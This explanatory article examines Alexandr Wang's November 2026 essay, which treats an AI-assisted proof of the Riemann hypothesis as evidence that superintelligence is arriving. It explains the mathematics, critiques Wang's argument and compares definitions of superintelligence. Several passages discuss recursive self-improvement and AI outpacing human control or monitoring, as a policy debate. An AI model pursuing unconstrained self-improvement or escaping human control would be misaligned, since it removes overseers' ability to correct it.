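# Alexandr Wang's use of the Riemann hypothesis proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving

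## The theorem, the essay and the people involved

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay on the social network X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Wang took a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as a sign that it was approaching. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and released it two days before the essay. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

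The proof's value as evidence about superintelligence depends partly on what the theorem is and how mathematicians regarded it before AI was involved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. The first few are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Every other whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, which is why number theorists treat primes as basic. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly, and it is hard to predict where the next one will fall. It is easier to estimate how many primes there are up to some number x. Mathematicians write this count as π(x), where π is the name of a function and not the constant 3.14159...

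At the end of the 18th century, Gauss and Legendre guessed that around a large number x, roughly one number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/log t for all t up to x gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x, called the logarithmic integral, or li(x). In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that the ratio of the true count to this estimate approaches 1. Their result, the prime number theorem, left open how large the difference between the two can become, which is the question the Riemann hypothesis addresses.

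Bernhard Riemann approached the count through the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had shown in the previous century that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. Riemann let s be a complex number a + bi, with a real part a and an imaginary part b, where i is the square root of −1. The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s exceeds 1, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except s = 1.

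The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. These trivial zeros are easy to account for. All the others, the non-trivial zeros, have a real part between 0 and 1. The first of them above the real axis lies at about 1/2 + 14.13i. Riemann calculated a few, found that each had real part 1/2, and thought it very probable that they all did. He wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof after some brief failed attempts. Bombieri, who wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, states the hypothesis in modern terms as "nontrivial zeros of ζ(s) have real part equal to" 1/2.

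Riemann also found a formula that connects these zeros to the primes. It starts with li(x) and corrects it with one term for each non-trivial zero. Each term behaves like a wave as x increases. The imaginary part of the zero determines how quickly the wave oscillates, and the real part determines how quickly it grows. A zero with real part 0.9 gives a wave that grows roughly like x to the power 0.9, while a zero with real part 1/2 gives one that grows roughly like √x. The zeros are also symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. The corrections therefore grow most slowly if all the non-trivial zeros are on the line.

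Elliott (2024), in *Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis*, expresses this with a single number, Θ, the exponent above which a power of x is large enough to contain the error and below which it is not. The Riemann hypothesis is that Θ = 1/2. The worst case is Θ = 1, which Elliott calls the "anti-Riemann hypothesis", and in 2024 nobody could rule it out.

Alpöge's proof settles both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the same statement for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These govern primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that end in 7.

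### The primes below one million

There are 78,498 primes below one million. The logarithmic integral gives about 78,628, which is too high by about 130, or one part in 600.

In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the gap for every x from 2,657 upwards is smaller than

(1/8π) · √x · log x

where π is this time the ordinary 3.14159. For x = 1,000,000 the square root is 1,000, the logarithm is about 13.8 and 8π is about 25.1, so the gap cannot exceed about 550. The actual gap is less than a quarter of that. Larger values of x leave even more room:

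| x | Primes up to x | Excess of li(x) over the count | Limit under the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 | about 550 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | about 1.1 million |
| 10²⁴ | about 1.84 × 10²² | about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | about 2.2 × 10¹² |

In each row the limit has roughly half as many digits as x. In practice, "real part 1/2" means that about the first half of the estimate's digits are reliable, however large x is.

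None of these rows needed Alpöge's proof. Computers had already confirmed that every zero with an imaginary part up to 3 trillion lies on the line, and *Improving bounds on prime counting functions by partial verification* (2021) uses this to show that Schoenfeld's limit holds for all x up to about 1.1 × 10²⁶. Before Alpöge, nobody had proved it for every x. Mathematicians have good reason to insist on such a proof, because numerical evidence about primes has misled them before. In the table li(x) is always too high, and nobody has found a specific x where it is too low, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that there are infinitely many.

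### The standing of the problem before 2026

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert included the Riemann hypothesis in his list of problems for the coming century. It was one of seven unsolved problems among which the Clay Mathematics Institute equally divided a $7 million prize fund, announced on 24 May 2000, as Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles record in *The Millennium Prize Problems*. In his description of the problem for the prize, Bombieri wrote that many mathematicians considered it, together with its extensions, "probably the most important open problem in pure mathematics".

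One reason for this rank is how much other mathematics depends on the hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that thousands of published results assume it. For example, in 1923 G. H. Hardy and Littlewood showed that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes if the generalized hypothesis is true. In 1976 Gary Miller gave a test for whether a number is prime that was guaranteed to be both fast and correct only under the same assumption. Other mathematicians later proved the three-primes result (1937) and found a primality test guaranteed to be fast and correct (2002) without the hypothesis. Many other conditional results had no such replacement, and a proof of the hypothesis they assume makes them theorems.

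Popular writers sometimes promise more than this. Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery*, wrote that knowing the zeros would let number theorists say precisely where all the primes lie. That is true if every zero is known exactly, but the hypothesis fixes only their real parts, so it limits the error in the count of primes without removing it. Kanjilal (2026), in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, suggested that the proof may change cryptography. A direct effect seems doubtful, because a programmer who wanted to use Miller's test could already assume the hypothesis, and the program runs no faster now that the hypothesis is a theorem. The proof's methods could still have uses of their own.

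The problem also ranked so high because nobody could see how to approach it. In May 2026, six months before the proof, Howlett found that hardly anyone in the field was working on it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told him that "nothing is happening", and James Maynard of Oxford had no good idea of how to get started. Because few experts had spent recent years on the problem, its difficulty is somewhat harder to judge than its fame suggests. But most stayed away because they saw no promising approach, which is itself evidence of difficulty.

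Mathematicians had also begun to treat the problem as a measure of AI. At a Harvard workshop in October 2024, Howlett asked participants whether they would mind if an AI proved the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said he would not want to meet such an AI and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems".

Few people expected the question to become practical so soon. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecast for a resolution on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters on the site update slowly, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky,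 a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who called the hypothesis the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky wrote this after the proof, but Sutherland's remark shows that at least one expert had thought along these lines two years earlier.

### Wang, Alpöge and Claude

Wang became known through Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave Wang a central role in the company's AI work. Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and heads Meta Superintelligence Labs.

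Wang is a founder and executive, not a number theorist, so his view of how hard the problem was carries less weight than that of Kontorovich or Maynard. He has closer knowledge of where AI is heading, but he also has an interest in how its prospects are seen. Lichtenberg notes that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI infrastructure, and a belief that superintelligence is near helps to justify such spending. However, Wang was praising a competitor's result, and much of his essay was a warning. Sola (2026), in *Superintelligence*, thought the most interesting feature of the essay was that the head of such a laboratory was uneasy about the course of his own industry.

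Choosing a theorem was somewhat unusual for an AI executive, because companies normally show progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to score and compare models. The Riemann hypothesis was a single question that nobody had answered.

Alpöge is 34, according to Kanjilal. He is a number theorist who was a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows before he joined Anthropic's technical staff. The Riemann hypothesis had fascinated him since childhood, and as a student he planned to work on it decades later, once he had learned every tool that might matter. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text, including computer code and mathematical arguments. Alpöge says he guided the early stages and Claude then went well beyond him.

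### 20 to 22 November 2026

Work on the proof ran from 6 October to 16 November. On Friday 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, along with a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. He published no proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Maier notes that Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before, and that Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing in his note.

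Sutherland, the same mathematician who had not wanted to meet such an AI, was among the first to test the proof. By that evening he could report, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the code compiled without errors and that independent checking programs had accepted it. On Saturday 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the statement and the proof as correct and declared "full confidence" in the result. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

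Wang published his essay on Sunday 22 November, in response to a theorem that specialists had already confirmed, although mathematicians had yet to read and understand the argument and the Clay prize remained unclaimed. Some of the first press reports obscured this order of events. On the Monday, two days after the communities' statement, Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote that nobody had checked Alpöge's work, and Lichtenberg still called the proof a claim.

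Wang's essay was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. He wrote little about prime numbers. He thought it was clear that models would become intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of the process if it were unconstrained. He also objected to colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable, a view he called "lazy thinking". According to Lichtenberg, the post drew more than 8 million views in its first half day and alarmed commentators on both the American left and right. Wang then clarified, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable."

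## Wang's argument in five premises

### What Wang wrote

Wang began with the proof, then moved on to other fields, AI research, and finally human control. Writing as someone who had spent much of his life in mathematics and science, he saw the proof as "clearly marking the beginning of a significant change". Tahir (2026) quotes this opening at length in *'Superintelligence is arriving': Meta AI chief warns 2027 could change humanity's future*. Wang said that for most people who have studied mathematics, the proof represents "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment", and that no other human achievement matches its intellectual strength. He made the same comparison in his remark about the atomic bomb.

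*'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that Wang did not say which proof he meant or name its authors. He must have meant Alpöge's, because he said the work had the help of an "alien mind" that humans do not understand. A separate proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a Stanford researcher, did not use AI, and mathematicians have raised questions about it.

Wang traced the change to December 2024, when models began to ace the AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination), a contest for strong high-school students. In Tahir's paraphrase, Wang took this to show that the models' raw reasoning already exceeded what most everyday coding, engineering and business tasks require. He wrote that coding had since become nearly solved and that models had also gained powerful abilities in cybersecurity and in agentic work, where a model carries out a long series of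 steps on its own. AIME is the only benchmark that Kanchwala and Tahir report from the essay, and neither gives a score.

From there Wang generalised that the scientific and technical problems of making models more capable were "likely solved", in Kanchwala's paraphrase. He wrote that the barrier to AI greatly surpassing humanity in every field was "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Plumbing is his word for practical obstacles such as missing tools, data and connections. He expected AI to outperform the top human experts in almost every field once it got past these obstacles.

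He then wrote that most researchers would agree that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann hypothesis. He concluded that the models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" and would be superhuman at improving themselves. He added that they would also greatly speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

Some of the coverage made stronger claims than Wang did. Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and called the proof the beginning of a change. Tahir opens the article by saying that superintelligence should change humanity's future next year, whereas Wang said that people's actions during the next year would have great consequences. Sola reads Wang's essay as a projection, not a description of a state that AI has already reached in every field.

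### The reconstruction

Wang did not number his steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest intellectual feat yet.
2. An AI did it, or did the decisive part.
3. Most other work, AI research included, demands less intellect.
4. So the models are, or soon will be, intelligent enough for that work.
5. What is still missing (know-how, plumbing and experimentation) can be supplied.

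Wang concludes that superintelligence is arriving. Premise 4 is an intermediate conclusion, which he draws from the first three premises and then uses to support the rest of the argument.

Premise 1 is the easiest to dispute, but the argument depends on it much less than on premise 3, that proving the Riemann hypothesis was harder than writing software or running a business. Someone can accept premise 3 while ranking general relativity above the Riemann hypothesis, or while thinking such rankings are meaningless at the very top.

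Even if premise 1 is true, premise 3 may not be. Premise 1 ranks things that people have already accomplished, but the AI research that would lead to superintelligence is still to be done, and nobody knows how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Routine work at an AI company is surely easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, but "all of AI research" also includes discoveries that no one has made yet. In the passage that Tahir quotes, Wang supports the comparison only by saying that most researchers would agree with it.

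### From the proof to "intelligent enough"

Premise 4 follows if every task has a single difficulty score, anyone who can do one task can do every task with a lower score, and AI research has a lower score than proving the Riemann hypothesis. In that case, if Claude could prove the hypothesis, it can also do AI research.

Suppose that tasks make two separate demands, deductive reasoning and judgement about experiments, each scored out of 10. As an illustration, proving the hypothesis might require 10 for deduction and 2 for judgement, while AI research requires 6 and 5. AI research has the lower total and the lower maximum score, so most people would call it less demanding. But a model with 10 for deduction and 3 for judgement could prove the hypothesis and still fail at AI research.

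Wang's argument therefore needs either a single scale of difficulty or some reason to think that the models' other abilities have kept up with their mathematics. Sola rejects the single scale because a machine can check a formal proof, whereas a health policy has to deal with bodies, institutions and values. This seems to us the largest gap in the argument. Sola's examples are more persuasive for public policy, though, than for AI research, where much of the work is code and measurable results.

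A smaller gap is that Wang wrote that the proof came with the "help" of an AI, which is a weaker claim than premise 2. If Alpöge's guidance was necessary, the proof shows what an expert number theorist and Claude can do together, and it supports premise 4 only for similar partnerships. Automating all of AI research would require models that can work without the expert. Sola warns that giving Claude sole credit would erase Alpöge's part in choosing which approaches to pursue.

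Wang also generalized from one model to "the models". This step looks fairly safe, because Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #196*, four days after the essay, that further proofs were arriving quickly and that Google was now producing them too.

Premise 4 requires a model to reach a sufficient level regularly, which is harder to establish. The proof is evidence that a model can reach a very high level at its best, but a proof has to succeed only once, and a computer can discard the failed attempts. If a model has a good idea about one time in fifty, that may be enough to prove a theorem. In a field where each idea takes a month to test, the same rate is close to useless unless someone can pick out the good idea beforehand.

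Wang had one reply to all of these objections, his AIME example. By his account, models became very good at contest mathematics and then at coding, so skill at mathematics has predicted wider skill before. This is evidence for his view, but coding is unusually well suited to training models. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code for models to learn from, and a computer can run and test a new program within seconds.

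The example also suggests that models can be intelligent enough for a job long before they do it. If the models' reasoning already exceeded the demands of most engineering and business tasks in December 2024, premise 4 had been true of those tasks for almost two years when Wang wrote. Yet coding was the only work he described as nearly solved. The length of the delay depends on premise 5.

### From "intelligent enough" to superintelligence

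Of Wang's three remaining obstacles, plumbing is the easiest to overcome, since engineers know how to connect a model to a database or a laboratory instrument, and models can write much of the code. Experimentation is sometimes slow for reasons that greater intelligence can't remove. If doctors want to know how patients are doing five years after a treatment, they have to wait five years, although a better model might design a better trial or find an earlier sign of success.

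Wang treated know-how as separate from intelligence. An experienced surgeon or negotiator knows a great deal that is not in any textbook, and most people would count this as part of that person's expertise. Wang's definition makes it easier to say that intelligence is no longer the obstacle, but the missing know-how is just as hard to acquire.

Even if premises 4 and 5 are true, they show only that AI could do the work, not that it would exceed the best humans by a wide margin. Part of that margin could come from speed and numbers, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Wang also suggests a route through AI research. If models can automate that field, they can build better models, which can then handle the other fields.

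This route makes the argument narrower and in some ways stronger, because Premise 3 has to be true only of AI research, not of medicine or diplomacy. But it requires the improvements to continue. If each round of self-improvement yields half the gain of the round before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If each round instead yields at least as much as the last, the total grows until some resource runs out. Sola objects that nobody has demonstrated an unlimited loop, and that laboratories still depend on chips, energy, relevant data and money. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives no information about which of these patterns AI research would follow.

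Finally, premise 5 is that the missing pieces can be supplied, but the conclusion requires that somebody will supply them. This is a reasonable forecast, since companies are spending heavily to do so. But it depends on human choices, and Wang wanted people to choose differently.

### Control and the "handover"

Wang doubted that people could control unconstrained self-improvement, and Giella quotes him as finding it "equally hard" to imagine them controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Intelligence has no agreed unit, so "1000x smarter" is best read as "enormously smarter".

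The two doubts have different implications. If the danger is an unconstrained process, constraints might be enough. If nobody could control a system that far beyond humans, constraints on its development would only postpone the problem, unless they prevented anyone from building it. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Wang did not call for a halt.

Wang also used the proof in this part of the essay as a small example of people falling behind. Mathematicians had not fully digested it, he wrote, and nearly every field could similarly accelerate "beyond what humans can understand or monitor". A computer can confirm a proof before anyone understands it, but most fields have no such check, so the example probably understates his worry. Work on digesting the proof had started within days, however. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had used Claude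 to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 by 26 November.

Wang recommended that society not accept a "handover" to AI and that the industry build technology that gives all humans more agency. He strongly believed such technology was possible but thought building it would probably require every company to depart from the "default path". He wanted the industry to think about how it makes progress, as well as about safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and security. Kanchwala observes that Wang did not say whether Meta's own approach was part of the default path.

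AI companies and their critics were already using the word "handover" in an argument with each other. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes "handoverism" as planning to let AIs take charge. He thinks most AI companies know that this is deeply unwanted and have no better plan. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Critics had directed the charge mainly at Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length in the same week as Wang's essay. Mowshowitz's complaint seems to apply to Wang too, because Wang rejected the handover without explaining how a company that builds superintelligence would avoid one.

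One press report reversed Wang's objection to treating superintelligence as inevitable. Tahir reports him as saying that "ASI [artificial superintelligence] is inevitable" and that the only problem is how to build it safely. Lichtenberg quotes the preceding words, which show that Wang was describing this opinion to criticise it.

The correction also affects the conclusion of the five premises. Someone who thinks superintelligence is arriving but not inevitable must mean that it will arrive if companies carry on as they are. It is unclear what Wang thought people could still avoid. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) presents it as the transfer of decision-making power to AI, while Giella takes it as the path to superintelligence itself. Giella's reading fits the sentence about lazy thinking better, because there Wang criticised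 the view that superintelligence is inevitable.

### The reactions and Wang's reply

Jon Favreau, President Obama's former director of speechwriting, called the post "f—ing madness" and said elected officials should do everything they could to stop the leading AI companies from giving machines control of humanity. Megyn Kelly, a commentator on the right, listed earlier warnings from Anthropic, a former head of alignment at OpenAI and Elon Musk. Lichtenberg reports that she asked how many more it would take to get "the all-hands-on-deck reaction this deserves". The journalist Jemele Hill compared the moment to the part of a disaster film where everyone ignores the scientist and keeps making grocery lists.

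According to Faisal, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona shared Wang's essay within hours and repeated her call for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She co-sponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also freeze the training and release of models built with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Neither chamber's version had passed the committee stage when Wang wrote the essay.

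These people were responding to the warning about control and to the position of the man who gave it. None of them examined whether a proof about prime numbers was good evidence for the warning. The size of the reaction therefore does not support the five premises, although it shows how persuasive a senior insider can be.

Wang replied to Favreau the same week. He said his warning was not unique and that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He also said Meta was investing more in safety every day. As evidence of its restraint, he said Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse models by months, which Faisal attributed to safety concerns. He also cited Zuckerberg's call for all AI companies, including Meta, to use "the vast majority" of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of for recursive self-improvement.

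The delay is a concrete action that presumably had some downside for Meta, though the reason given for it comes from Wang. Zuckerberg's proposal is harder to assess, because a small share of a very large budget is still large. A tenth of $135 billion, the low end of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, is $13.5 billion. The proposal also leaves open what would happen if another company ignored it. Faisal notes that Zuckerberg had rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown from Amodei and from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

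### Meta's commercial position

Wang has a stake in this argument because Meta had committed so much money to the technology. In an October interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion (transcript in Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). "We haven't seen the models yet", he said of that moment, and he recalled asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports from the same interview that Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

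Lichtenberg notes that Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast in every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. It spent $34.91 billion on capital projects in the third quarter.

Wang's warning about control does not clearly serve the company's interest in justifying this spending. In an August essay, Zuckerberg was surprised that AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom", and proposed "delivering superintelligence to everyone" as the best path. Wang also spoke of empowerment, but his doubts about control sounded much closer to the talk Zuckerberg had complained about. They also gave supporters of a ban a useful quotation from inside Meta, which probably did not help the company.

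Wang praised a rival's proof but attributed the resulting abilities to "the models" in general. His claim that intelligence is no longer the obstacle also suits Meta. If the remaining obstacles are know-how, plumbing and experimentation, a rival with the best mathematical model has less of an advantage, and a company with Meta's money and number of users has more. We do not know whether this influenced him, and he may simply believe the claim. Still, Meta's interest in it is a reason to put little weight on the word "clearly" in his essay and more on evidence from people with no stake in Meta.

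## What "superintelligence" means and whether one proof could show it

People in the AI industry use the word "superintelligence" in very different ways. Lichtenberg quotes Zuckerberg telling investors in January 2026 that it would be a big year for "delivering personal superintelligence", which sounds like a consumer product. Giella reports that on the day of Wang's essay, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX would be "using a lot of SI". Philosophers and AI researchers have usually meant something far more demanding by the word.

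### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

An early definition comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This inference depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed everyone only at number theory would not necessarily be good at designing machines. Wang described the same loop of machines designing better machines, but he started from a theorem and needed premise 3 (that AI research demands less intellect) to connect it to machine design.

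The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the modern meaning of "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability. Such an intellect could be a single computer, a network of computers or living tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom's later wordings differ only slightly. A piece for the website Edge says "every significant cognitive domain", and the 2014 book *Superintelligence* says "virtually all domains of interest". All three definitions allow a few exceptions, such as judging wine, but they exclude a machine that excels in only one field.

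The 2014 book also describes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for a reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*.

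It is hard to tell from a finished proof which of these abilities produced it. A mind that thought like a good number theorist, but 1,000 times faster, would get through a year of thinking in just under nine hours. It might reach the same theorem as a slower and deeper mind. The ratio of the 167 years since Riemann's conjecture to the six weeks that Alpöge and Claude took is very weak evidence of how fast Claude thinks. It is about 1,500, similar to Wang's "1000x", but few people were working on the problem for much of that time, and Claude had learned from mathematics that nobody had in 1859.

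### Performance and generality

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes AI systems by their performance and, separately, their generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

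Their performance levels run from Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through Competent (at least the 50th percentile), Expert (90th) and Exceptional (99th) to Superhuman (better than every human). They use "artificial superintelligence" only for a system that is both superhuman and general.

A general system's rating depends on the minimum level it reaches across most tasks. A model that is superhuman at mathematics, expert at coding and at the 50th percentile in most other work would be rated a Competent AGI. Even if its mathematics then improved to an unprecedented level, its rating would not change, because its weaker abilities determine it.

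According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this scheme for treating generality as a yes-or-no property. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five degrees of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, and calls a general model with expert-level ability in some areas a "specialized generalist". That term probably fits what the proof alone shows about Claude better than "narrow" or "general" does.

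### Attempts to measure general ability

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no test for their levels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify one, but for human-level AI, not superintelligence. Under its definition, an AGI must match the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper uses a long-established psychological theory of human abilities to divide intelligence into ten parts, such as general knowledge, visual processing and long-term memory storage, each worth up to 10% of the total score.

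OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, which covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, but it had 0% for storing new long-term memories. Proving the Riemann hypothesis could not have raised its mathematics score. These 2025 results do not describe the models of late 2026, but the ceiling is part of the method and applies to any model tested. It suits a test of whether a system has reached the human level, but it prevents the test from measuring how far above that level a system is.

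*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does try to measure superintelligence. It compares the AI with teams of experts instead of individuals, and groups the tasks into families. For each family, the AI's margin is

m = (AI's average score − experts' average score) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the difference from task to task. A typical requirement is m ≥ 2. A superintelligence must surpass the experts in this way in every family tested, and must also show sustained self-improvement.

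This tests whether a lead is real, not whether it is large. If s is 10 points, an average lead of 2 points is enough with 100 tasks, and 0.2 points is enough with 10,000. A single proof is only one task, so there is no spread of differences from which to calculate s, and therefore no margin.

No test of this kind has become standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to work by Morris and colleagues, finds that existing efforts still don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

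### Wang's own definitions

Wang had published a definition before the essay. In March 2025, with Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which applies the word to systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". The definitions differ in whom they compare the AI with, how many activities they cover and how large a lead they require:

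| Source | Compared with | Range | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any human, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far ahead |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every human | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Humans | Virtually all tasks | Vast |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, 2025 | Teams of experts | Every family of tasks tested | Statistically detectable |
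| Wang's essay, 2026 | Humans | Every field | "1000x" |

Wang's essay contains two thresholds. He expected AI to outperform top human experts in almost every field, which is close to what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. His doubts about control concerned the "1000x smarter" system, which is well beyond that level. An AI could pass the lower threshold and remain short of the higher one for years. It isn't clear from the essay's title which of the two is arriving.

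His list of remaining obstacles also only partly fits these definitions. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it could do, even if no one has deployed it, so a model could count as superhuman at diagnosis without a connection to a hospital's database, but not without the know-how it needs to diagnose well.

### Superhuman at one task, in one discipline, or nearly everywhere

Someone might conclude from the proof that AI is superhuman at one task, across mathematics, or at nearly everything. Only the last would be superintelligence by any definition in the table.

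Even the claim that the proof shows superhuman ability at one task is uncertain. Alpöge and Claude did something that no human had done, but so does everyone who proves an open conjecture. Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, after more than 350 years of failed attempts by others, and nobody concluded that he was superhuman. A single proof also can't show reliability in the way that repeated chess games can. An engine that wins thousands of games against grandmasters has shown that it is reliably better than they are.

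Solving famous open problems is a repeatable task, so other results add to the evidence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams notes that AI had already produced a computer-checked solution to another Millennium Prize problem earlier in the year. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-verified proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Together, these results are much better evidence that AI surpasses people at solving open problems than any one of them alone.

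To be superhuman across mathematics, an AI would also have to choose good questions, invent useful concepts and explain results to others, which are a large part of what mathematicians do. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the output. A proof of one theorem could not show whether AI surpasses mathematicians at all these tasks.

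One proof can't show that an AI surpasses humans nearly everywhere, because it is a success at only one task. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a superhuman AGI by its performance in games, in the mathematical sense that covers many kinds of strategic situation. The AI must outperform a human in at least one game, never do worse than the human in any game, and never play below the average level in the judgement of experts. One success is enough for the first condition but can't establish the other two, which apply to every game and can be refuted by a single failure. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to its levels. To reach a level, a system has to pass a separate threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result there, so no level depends on "a single monolithic test".

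### Four test cases

The chess engine Stockfish is far better than any human at chess and can do nothing else. Morris and colleagues classify it as superhuman but narrow, and it meets none of the definitions in the table. Sources sometimes disagree about a system's level of performance. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the same levels to rate the Go program AlphaGo superhuman, while Morris and colleagues put it one level lower, but both classify it as narrow.

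AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at this task. Proteins matter throughout biology, so this one narrow ability has consequences across a large field. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is similar, since thousands of results depend on it. Those consequences make the proof valuable, but we can't infer from them how many other things the prover can do.

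Suppose a woman proves the Riemann hypothesis but is ordinary at everything else. She programs a little, negotiates badly and has average judgement about people. She would deserve the top prizes in mathematics, but she would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, she would get the same score as any other well-educated adult. A thousand copies of her would make a formidable number theory department, but they would all still negotiate badly.

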